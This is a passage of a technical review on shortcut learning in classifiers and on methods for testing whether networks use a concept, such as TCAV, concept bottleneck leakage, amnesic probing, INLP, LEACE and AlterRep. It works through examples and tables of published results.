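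Zech and colleagues had reported on the markers two years earlier, so the shoulders are the better example of an unexpected find. The shoulder example also shows that testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut, because the patients' positioning differed in a similar way in the Spanish data. DeGrave and colleagues infer that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure it directly.

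### Varying how much a network encodes

Some attributes are harder to judge than a metal token. Age affects the risk of many diseases, so a medical classifier may have good reason to use it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, define a shortcut in such cases as an effect of the attribute that makes the classifier less fair without making it much more accurate. Their test has three steps:

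1. Add a second output to the network that predicts the patient's age.
2. Train many versions, strengthening the training signal from this output in some and reversing it in others, so that the networks encode more or less about age.
3. Check whether the versions that encode less about age are fairer, and whether they still diagnose as well.

They measured unfairness by how much the error rates changed with age. For each task they trained 125 networks and calculated the rank correlation between a network's error in predicting age and its unfairness. A negative correlation means that networks with less information about age were fairer. Effusion is fluid around the lungs:

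| Task | Average age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age gap increased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, age gap removed | about 0 | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The acne classifier encoded age strongly and missed more cases in older patients, but Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was not the cause. That conclusion seems too confident, because the classifier's correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that they treat as evidence of a shortcut, and only the usual significance threshold separates the two.

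The effusion results are more convincing evidence that a network can encode an attribute without relying on it heavily. Among networks that could predict age about equally well, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data, and by 47% after training on the data with the larger gap. However, the test works only for an attribute someone has already named, and because it trains new networks, its result applies more to a training method than to a particular finished classifier.

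Automatic shortcut detectors often measure only what a network encodes. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them on activations from chest X-ray networks. Three of the detectors raised a false alarm every time on artificial data without a shortcut. Of the other ten, between three and five flagged sex on one large dataset, depending on the network. These flags are mostly evidence that a network encodes sex, and much weaker evidence that its diagnoses depend on it.

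### Testing a concept with TCAV

TCAV, the tool that gave colour the highest score in Goyal's experiment with coloured bars, also starts from a named concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, explain how to test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score:

1. Collect some pictures of striped things and some random pictures.
2. Run them through the network and record the activations at one layer.
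3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector v perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector, which points towards "striped".
4. For each zebra photo x, calculate how the zebra score would change if its activations moved slightly in that direction.
5. Report the share of zebra photos for which the score would rise.

The fourth step uses the formula

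S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) stands for the activations and h for the part of the network that turns them into the zebra score. A random direction should raise the score for about half of the photos, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and test whether the results differ from 0.5.

TCAV is more informative than a probe alone because its fourth step concerns the network's output. But that step relies on the direction found in the third step, which may represent something other than the concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that concept vectors often separate the pictures accurately while relying heavily on features that are only correlated with the concept.

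The score is also unstable because it counts the photos with a positive S(x) and ignores the size of the values. An S(x) of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10, and a tiny shift in v can change whether a photo is counted. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces this abrupt cutoff with a smooth function. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) adds that using more random pictures may not stabilize the score if S(x) is zero for some photos.

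In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) attribute many of the false alarms to testing one concept at a time. Their method estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the label. To test it, they added a microscope lens to photos of skin lesions and examined a network trained without the lens, using sets of photos in which the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma. The share of importance that a linear probe gave the lens rose to as much as 12%, while ICON's stayed below 1% in the last two layers. In networks trained with the lens on 0–90% of the melanomas, the share ICON gave the lens in the final output rose from about 0 to 43%.

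Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to a network that distinguished binge drinkers from other people by their brain scans with 60% accuracy, and ICON identified sex as a shortcut. Like TCAV, ICON needs a list of concepts, but it also reports how much of the variation the list fails to explain. A large unexplained share can mean that the list is missing an important concept, although it doesn't show which one. It can also mean that the network encodes the listed concepts in a way that a linear method cannot capture.

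### Bottlenecks that leak

A concept bottleneck model is supposed to prevent shortcuts that rely on anything outside a fixed list of concepts. One part scores the image on each concept, such as "hump" or "horns", and a second part predicts the label from those scores alone. If the background is not on the list, it should not affect the prediction.

In practice, the scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose the first part gives "hump" a score of 0.92 for a camel on sand and 0.90 for a camel on grass. Both scores correctly indicate a hump, but the second part can use the second decimal to predict the background. Accurate concepts can therefore still leak information, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out.

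*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines two kinds of leakage. Inter-concept leakage means that the score for one concept contains extra information about another. Task leakage means that a score contains more information about the label than the true concept does:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true value of the concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it and Y is the label. I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

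A low leakage score doesn't rule out shortcuts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average task leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model, 0.108 for a probabilistic version and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's concepts hardly leak because it predicts the label from the image instead of from them, so the design gives no protection against shortcuts.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round every score to yes or no before the second part uses it. Rounding removes the second decimal, but it would not help if the first part tended to detect humps wherever there was sand, because the rounded scores would still contain information about the background.

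### Planted shortcuts and people who don't know about them

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal an unknown shortcut. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in a single class of the training images. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes. The network counted as a shortcut model if the cue moved more than 85% of these images to the cue's class, and as a normal model if no cue moved 10% or more.

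They then scored each heatmap's visual similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For hand X-rays with a tag, the heatmaps of shortcut models scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, but those of normal models, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A tag highlighted in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it, so the edits that followed the heatmaps in the horse and COVID-19 studies were essential.

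The heatmap methods were poor at revealing the blur even when it was present. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but not the blur. Its scores for the other concepts did not indicate a problem.

In a second experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only one group about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings:

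| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: shortcut model | Told: normal model | Told: shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who didn't know about the shortcuts, and that only TCAV led people who did know to reject the shortcut model. With heatmaps or TCAV, people who had not been told still rated the shortcut model one point lower than the normal one, but their rating was neutral, which would not keep a faulty classifier out of a hospital. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts.

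These results are compatible with the discovery of the horse tag, which was small, visible, oddly placed, and present in the inspected photos. When Adebayo and colleagues examined images without the planted cue, a heatmap had nothing to highlight. And if a network relies on blur, its heatmap may be bright over the background without revealing that the blur matters.

### Putting the explanation into words

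A newer approach turns explanations into lists of words. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, used it on classifiers that recognise sounds. They silenced different parts of a clip to find the 10% of moments that most affected the classifier's answer. Six AI models described the sounds in these moments, and a language model summarised the descriptions for each class. A concept stayed on the list if at least three of the six models supported it.

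The researchers didn't insert any sounds. Instead, they trained classifiers on clips in which the target sound naturally occurred together with another, such as applause with laughter. They tested each classifier on clips with and without the second sound. The scores average the accuracy on target clips and on other clips, so guessing gives 50%:

| Target and second sound | With second sound | Without it | Related concept on the list |
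|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

The method clearly named three of the four shortcuts, and its description of the fourth, "continuous sound", might help a listener identify the wind. The dog and clock pair is a particularly useful test because the classifier could have used the clock but did just as well without it, and the method correctly left the clock out. A tool that only reported which sounds occur together would have wrongly listed it. But one such pair is too few to estimate how often the method raises false alarms.

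The scores are also harder to compare because the clips with and without the second sound were different recordings. A classifier trained on birds without wind also did worse on the clips without wind (76.2%) than on those with it (84.5%), so the clips without wind seem to be harder. This could account for nearly half of the drop for birds. It can't explain the drop for liquids, since the classifier trained on liquids without the second sound scored 82.9% on both sets.

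Bolaños and colleagues tested whether the right word appeared on a list, but not whether a person who didn't know the answer would pick it out. The list for a classifier trained on applause without laughter contained "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". The explosion was probably a misheard burst of applause, and the beep may have been music cut short. The researchers consider the beep and the crowd noise possible further shortcuts, but they didn't test whether the classifier used either. A short list of words is much easier to check than the heatmaps in Adebayo's study, but someone still has to decide which words are suspicious and then test them.

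### Searching the data for suspects

Another option is to search the dataset for shortcuts before training the classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the patients with COVID-19 from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. Both properties predicted the label in COVIDx, a public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals.

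Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, look for shortcuts without having to choose the properties in advance. They studied classifiers of encrypted internet traffic, which try to identify, for example, the app that sent a packet, without reading the packet's contents. Their tool extracts every field of the packets, such as addresses and timestamps, and ranks the fields by how much information each gives about the label, corrected for chance. An expert then checks the top-ranked fields for any with no sensible connection to the label. Across 19 datasets, they sorted the suspicious fields into three types: those that reveal the label because of how people collected the data, those whose absolute values identify a device or session, and those that reflect the network environment.

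The ranking doesn't involve a classifier, so it can show only that a cue is available. A ranking of single fields can also miss shortcuts. It would put cues like Feng's code words, which reveal the label only in pairs, at the bottom. These cues are a counterexample to Wang and colleagues' argument that any field a classifier uses as a shortcut must carry some information about the label and should therefore appear near the top.

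## Does erasing a concept inside the network show whether it was used?

A probe can show whether a network encodes the cues at the top of Wang and colleagues' ranking, but not whether the network uses them. The probe may be detecting something correlated with the cue, as when the verdict on the animal predicted the background. The network may also carry information that its later layers ignore. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the example of information left over from earlier processing. And a probe with enough capacity can learn meaningless labels. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. A large difference suggests that the activations contain the cue, but not that the rest of the network uses it.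 To find that out, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing whatever the probe can read. If a network needs to know a word's part of speech to do its task, it should do worse without that information. Their test has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations at one layer.
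2. Edit the activations until no such probe can predict it.
3. Run the rest of the network on the edited activations and measure how much worse it does.
4. Do the same after removing an equal number of random directions, since almost any edit does some damage.
5. Add the true values of the property to the edited activations, retrain the output layer, and see whether performance recovers. If it doesn't, the edit removed something else as well.

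They applied this to BERT, whose original training task was to predict words that had been masked in a text. In the first experiment the words were visible, so BERT only had to name a word it could see, and it was right about 94% of the time. The edits were to its last layer. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

| Property | Commonest class | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right without the property | Words right without random directions |
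|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, basic | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses the first four properties at this point but not the phrase boundaries, although a probe can detect those boundaries well. They also report that a probe's accuracy doesn't predict how much the network relies on the property, with a rank correlation close to zero (0.085).

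That correlation is weak evidence. Raw accuracy overstates how well the probe detects names, because most words aren't names and a probe that always predicted "not a name" would be right 86.1% of the time. If the properties are ranked by how much the probe improves on always guessing the most common class, the correlation with the drop in word accuracy is 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish either correlation. The size of the drop also follows the number of removed directions exactly, from 738 down to 22, and Elazar and colleagues warn that this makes the properties hard to compare.

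Phrase boundaries are a better example of information that a network encodes but doesn't need, though this also depends on the set-up. When the words were masked, removing information about where phrases end lowered BERT's accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

The kind of mistake BERT made is more convincing evidence that it used part of speech than the size of the drop in accuracy. When words were masked, removing the basic part of speech lowered its accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82.3% to 16.6%, while removing random directions did no harm. After the edit, it predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "final" instead of "a". It predicted a noun or verb for 200 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks before the edit and for 3,982 afterwards, a confusion that general damage would probably not produce.

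### How to erase a concept

The second step used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property multiplies the activations x by a list of weights w and adds up the results. Only the part of x that lies along w affects its answer, so INLP subtracts that part:

x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

Now w·x′ is always 0, so the probe gives the same output for every input. A new probe can usually still predict the concept using another direction, so INLP trains one, removes its direction, and repeats this until new probes do no better than guessing the most common class.

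Linear erasure removes only what a linear probe can read. In Ravfogel's experiment with word vectors, it reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling "male" from "female" words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still do it with 85.0% accuracy. A network's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed the basic part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. BERT had evidently recovered much of the information in a form that a linear probe could read.

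INLP also removes a lot. This version of BERT represents each word with 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. Later methods make smaller edits. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as a game between a linear predictor trained to recover the concept and a linear transformation of limited rank trained to prevent this. Mean projection removes the directions between the classes' average activations. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single such projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

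*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) derives the smallest edit that hides a concept from linear probes. The paper first proves that activations can't improve a linear probe's predictions of the concept if, and only if, their average is the same for every class of the concept. Equivalently, every activation has zero covariance with the concept. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear probe's average output for a class depends only on that class's average activations. With any convex loss function, including the usual ones, variation around that average output can't lower the expected loss. So if all classes have the same average activations, no linear probe can do better than one that ignores the activations.

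"Learn nothing" means only that a linear probe cannot lower its loss by using the activations. Suppose an activation is 0 for photos with sand and either +1 or −1, equally often, for photos with grass. Its average is 0 for both backgrounds, so a linear probe trained in the usual way would ignore it. But its square is always 0 for sand and 1 for grass, so a nonlinear probe could identify the background every time.

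Many edits meet the condition. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

Reading from right to left:

- E[x] is the average of the activations, which the formula subtracts first.
- W "whitens" the result: it rescales and mixes the activations so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1.
- P keeps only the part of the whitened activations that is correlated with the concept. In symbols, it is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ, where Σ is the matrix of covariances between the activations and the concept.
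- W⁺ reverses the whitening.

What comes out is the part of x that gives linear information about the concept, and LEACE subtracts it from x.

Unlike INLP and RLACE, LEACE doesn't have to train a predictor. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, LEACE was about 100 times faster than RLACE. It was also the only one of the three methods to reduce probes' accuracy to chance with a small edit, though RLACE came close.

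### Repeating the test with smaller edits

Belrose and colleagues then repeated amnesic probing on BERT, erasing information about 18 parts of speech from one layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left probes slightly better than guessing the most common class. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses the information. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect up to layer 8 and its greatest effect at layer 11. The LEACE result is more credible because INLP removed so much other information.

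LEACE's edits are small enough to apply at every layer in turn, which prevents later layers from making the concept linearly readable again. Belrose and colleagues did this to seven language models and measured how well the models predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the score was 0.69 after erasing random directions and 1.73 after erasing part of speech with LEACE. They take this as strong evidence that such models rely heavily on part of speech.

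The exact figure is less informative. An older method called SAL, which also satisfies the condition for hiding the concept but makes larger changes, raised it to 3.24. Belrose and colleagues point out that SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the effect, and the same could be true of LEACE. After LEACE, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia scored 3.57, worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only how common each token is, without part of speech or context. The edit must therefore have done more to Pythia than remove one kind of information.

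In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the rest of the original test, including both controls. The table shows BERT's accuracy at naming visible words, with the result for random directions in brackets. Accuracy was 94.1% before any edit.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, detailed | Part of speech, basic |
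|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In this rerun, INLP failed the first control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions did even more harm. Mean projection and LEACE passed it every time, with at most 45 directions removed. They also did better on the control that gives the true values back, where accuracy after retraining rose to between 96.6% and 96.8% in all six cases, while INLP reached only 87.1% for grammatical relations.

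These results support Elazar and colleagues' view that BERT uses all three properties, but they greatly change the estimates. The apparent drop in accuracy from erasing grammatical relations shrinks from 87 points in the original study to 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. The detailed part of speech now seems to matter more than grammatical relations, reversing the original order. The pattern of mistakes partly persisted. Accuracy on determiners still fell sharply under the smaller edits, while accuracy on verbs was unaffected.

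### How an unused concept can seem to matter

Even the smallest possible erasure can give the wrong answer if the concept is correlated with something the classifier does use. Suppose the activations are two standard normal variables, a and b, with a correlation of 0.8. The classifier outputs the sign of a and does not use b.

To erase b, LEACE needs the covariances with b, which are 0.8 for a and 1 for b itself. (The formula also works for concepts that are numbers, if the probe minimises squared error.) In this case it simplifies to

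r(a, b) = (a − 0.8b, 0)

The classifier still outputs the sign of the first number, which is now a − 0.8b. The covariance of a with a − 0.8b is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, and the standard deviation of a − 0.8b is 0.6, so their correlation is 0.36/0.6 = 0.6. Two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, or 0.705 here. So the erasure changes about 30% of the answers, although the classifier never used b.

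| Edit | What is left | Answers that stay the same | Can a linear probe still predict b? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set b to zero | a and 0 | 100% | Yes, with a correlation of 0.8 |
| LEACE | a − 0.8b and 0 | About 70% | No |
| INLP, two rounds | 0 and 0 | 50% | No |

Setting b to zero correctly shows whether the classifier uses b, but b can still be partly predicted from a. INLP would therefore remove b in its first round and a in its second, leaving the classifier no information to use.

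In this example, no linear edit can both hide b from linear probes and preserve a. Any number left after the edit has the form pa + qb, and its covariance with b is 0.8p + q. Hiding b requires this covariance to be zero, so q must equal −0.8p, and whatever is left must be a multiple of a − 0.8b.

The controls would not reveal the problem either. In a real network, a and b would be two directions among hundreds, and removing a random one would hardly affect a. Restoring b would also bring performance back completely, since a retrained layer could add 0.8b to a − 0.8b and recover a. The high recovery scores for LEACE and mean projection are therefore good evidence that these methods remove little beyond what predicts the property, but the scores can't show whether BERT was using the property itself or something correlated with it.

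Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) propose a partial remedy called SPLICE in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. It hides the concept as LEACE does, but also preserves the covariance between the activations and the label of the main task. They prove that preserving this covariance makes no difference if someone retrains the last layer afterwards without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). It can matter in amnesic probing, where the network must stay unchanged. SPLICE did better than earlier methods on benchmarks of gender bias. In the example with a and b, however, SPLICE would only multiply a − 0.8b by about 2.8, which doesn't change its sign.

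Balanced data would help more. If a and b were uncorrelated in the data used to compute the edit, LEACE would set b to zero and leave a unchanged, and the classifier's answers would stay the same.

### Probes that mix in other features

INLP has a further problem because it relies on trained probes. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe can use other features even when the concept's own features are easy to read and always right. Their proof covers probes that maximise the margin, meaning the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example. Such a probe will use the main task's features as well, if these also separate the examples nearest the boundary.

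Four examples show why. Let c be a number that reveals the concept and t a number that the main task uses. The concept is present in two examples, where (c, t) is (1, 1) and (3, −1), and absent in the other two, where (c, t) is (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only c classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that adds c and t also classifies them correctly, but with a margin of √2 (about 1.41), so training favours it. When INLP removes this probe's direction, it replaces t with (t − c)/2. The erasure was meant to remove reliance on the concept, but it makes a classifier that used only t depend on c as well.

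Kumar and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by erasing concepts from classifiers that had no reason to use them. For MultiNLI, the task was to recognise contradictions, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". They trained the classifier on data in which this concept never varied, then used INLP to erase it. If INLP had removed only negation, the classifier should have been unaffected. Instead, its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP. Accuracy stayed above chance only when they were uncorrelated, as the example with a and b would suggest.

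Stopping the erasure early isn't a safe solution. Kumar and colleagues used a synthetic dataset where the concept was sentence length, so they could change it directly and measure the effect. Length and label agreed in 80% of examples. They stopped INLP when the classifier's accuracy began to drop. At that point, changing the length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

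They conclude that amnesic probing will wrongly indicate that such classifiers use the concept. The control with random directions might catch some of these errors, but a random direction is unlikely to match one of the few the task depends on. They recommend a more direct check, applying the erasure to a classifier known not to use the concept and seeing whether its behavior changes.

When researchers can change the concept in the text itself, they can compare an erasure method's estimate with the measured effect of the change. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) does this with CVs, symptom descriptions and interviews, all generated by a language model. Researchers can change one concept in these texts and let the change affect the concepts that depend on it. The paper compares linear erasure with several other approaches. Methods that look for a similar text with the desired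 value of the concept did best overall, much as the crude matching method did on CEBaB's restaurant reviews.

### How a used concept can seem not to matter

Erasing a concept can also make it look unused when the network does use it. Like the classifier that added up points for the cow and the grass, a network may give the same answers without one of the concepts it uses. Elazar and colleagues guard against this by also measuring how much the probabilities of all possible words shift. But this measurement can only detect the influence of information that the edit has actually removed.

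*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tested amnesic probing on a task where the features that determined the answer were known. In each pair of sentences, the second replaced a noun phrase in the first with a more general, more specific or unrelated one. Whether the first sentence entails the second depends on the relation between the two phrases and on the context around them. "Some dogs bark" entails "some animals bark", but "no dogs bark" doesn't entail "no animals bark". The table gives the results for a version of RoBERTa given extra training on such sentences. It was 79.8% accurate before any erasure.

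| Erased | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Change in the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | 80.6% | 40.2% | +0.1 points |
| Type of context | 87.7% | 41.4% | −0.1 points |
| Both together | 64.5% | 20.5% | +0.3 points |
| The label itself | 78.1% | 40.6% | −1.6 points |

By the usual reasoning, the classifier uses neither of the features that determine the right answer. It could be using some other pattern in the sentences, but that wouldn't explain the last row, where the final part of the network still predicted the label correctly 78% of the time after INLP had supposedly erased it. The information must still have been there, even though the probes could no longer detect it. In another version of RoBERTa, erasing the label did lower accuracy, by 16.5 points.

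Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too little. The features had only two or three classes, so INLP removed few of the activations' many dimensions, and the rest may have contained the same information in other forms. The final part of a standard RoBERTa classifier also includes a non-linear step, so it may be able to use information that linear probes miss. The same doubts apply to BERT's phrase boundaries, which have two classes each. INLP removed only 36 and 22 directions for them.

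*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) reports a similar result with images of simple shapes. After one round of INLP, probes could barely detect the erased concept, such as whether the shapes formed a row or a ring, but the classifier still told these layouts apart much better than chance. More rounds harmed its use of all the concepts, not just the erased one. Lovering and Pavlick say they can't tell whether the fault lies with the network's representation or the erasure.

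Rozanova and colleagues propose the opposite edit, "mnestic" probing, which runs INLP as before but keeps only the directions that the probes found. They add these directions back step by step and compare how quickly the classifier's accuracy rises with the rate for random directions.

These results made more sense. Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers kept the directions for the label or for both features together, and almost as sharply when they kept those for the relation between the phrases. With the directions for the type of context, accuracy rose not much faster than with random directions, so the researchers don't conclude that the classifier needs them.

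This version needs many random comparisons because the results vary so much. In some cases as few as three random directions gave the full accuracy, while in others they gave far less. Accuracy will also rise eventually whichever directions are added first, since adding enough of them restores the original activations.

Keeping only the probe's directions doesn't solve the problem of correlated concepts either. In the example with a and b, the first direction INLP finds is b. Keeping only b leaves the classifier with no information about a, so its accuracy stays at chance, which correctly suggests that it doesn't use b. But the second direction is a, and adding it restores all the original answers. Someone who looked only at the result after two rounds would wrongly conclude that the classifier used b.

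## Is replacing a concept's value a better test than erasing it?

Erasing a concept leaves it unclear what the network should do next. If BERT's activations no longer show whether a subject is singular or plural, a wrong verb could result from the missing information or from general damage to the network. Replacing the concept's value gives a more specific prediction. In a counterfactual intervention, researchers change "singular" to "plural" in the activations and let the network continue from there. If the network uses the concept, its answer should fit the new value. Pfungst used the same logic when he made the horse Clever Hans tap 14 instead of 7.

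### Pushing activations across a probe's boundary

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) introduced a method called AlterRep and tested it on sentences such as "The skater the officers love is happy", with the verb "is" masked. The verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it must agree with "skater". If BERT's activations wrongly indicated that the verb was inside the clause, BERT should make it agree with "officers" and predict "are".

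AlterRep starts with INLP, which finds directions w that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. Let h_w be the part of the activations h that lies along w, and h_N what remains without any of these parts. INLP keeps only h_N. AlterRep puts the other parts back, but reverses those that indicate the wrong value:

h⁺ = h_N + α Σ s_w h_w

Here h⁺ encodes "inside the clause", and s_w is −1 if the probe for w currently predicts "outside" and 1 if it predicts "inside". With α = 1, reversing a part reflects it across the probe's boundary. Ravfogel and colleagues used eight directions and α = 4, so a value of −1.5 along w became +6.

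Before any edit, BERT gave the wrong verb form a probability of 8%. Encoding the verb as inside the clause at layer 7 of 12 raised this by 14 percentage points. Encoding it as outside the clause lowered the probability by at most 2 points, but it was already low. In sentences where BERT originally gave the wrong form the higher probability, the reduction reached 16 points. The edits made no significant difference in sentences where they shouldn't affect agreement, such as those in which both nouns are plural. Edits along random directions did not produce this pattern.

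Even after the most effective edit, BERT still gave the correct verb a higher probability most of the time. The edit changed only the activations for the masked verb, so later layers could still get information about the clause from the other words. Probes could detect the clause boundaries in every layer, but only edits to the middle layers had the predicted effect. Ravfogel and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the negative results, since a linear edit may miss information that later layers use nonlinearly.

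AlterRep has the same problem with correlated concepts as INLP. In the earlier example, the classifier outputs the sign of a and ignores b, and a and b have a correlation of 0.8. To test whether the classifier uses b, INLP first finds the direction of b. Reversing b changes no answers, which is the correct result. In a second round, INLP finds the direction of a. Pushing both a and b to the positive side then makes the classifier answer "positive" for every input, which wrongly suggests that b determines its answers.

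Other methods use a nonlinear probe g and change the activations until g gives the desired answer. They look for edited activations h′ that

minimise loss(g(h′), z′), with |h′ᵢ − hᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where z′ is the new value of the concept and ε limits how far each number may move. They find h′ by following the gradient of the loss. Researchers make adversarial examples in much the same way. The danger is therefore that the edit fools the probe without changing anything that the rest of the network uses.

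### Complete edits and selective edits

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared six methods on BERT. They used real sentences structured like "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". Each method had to change or erase the subject's grammatical number without altering that of the noun nearer the verb.

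An edit is complete to the extent that it gives the target concept its intended value, and selective to the extent that it leaves other concepts unchanged. Canby and colleagues measured both with separate validation probes, which they trained on other sentences where the two nouns' numbers were uncorrelated. Let P be the probabilities that a validation probe gives to "singular" and "plural", and d the distance between two such sets of probabilities (with two values, the difference in the probability of either one). For a replacement:

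- completeness C = 1 − d(P after the edit, P intended), for the subject
- selectivity S = 1 − d(P after the edit, P before it) / m, for the other noun
- reliability R = 2CS / (C + S)

For a replacement, the intended probability of the new value is 100%, and m is the largest possible distance. For an erasure, the intended probabilities are 50% each, and the distance is doubled so that completeness (C) can still range from 0 to 1. Reliability (R) is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either score is low. An edit that changes nothing could have a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0, which would give it a reliability of 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5.

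These are the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Replaces, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replaces, gradient-based | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Replaces, gradient-based | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Replaces, gradient-based | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
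| INLP | Erases, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

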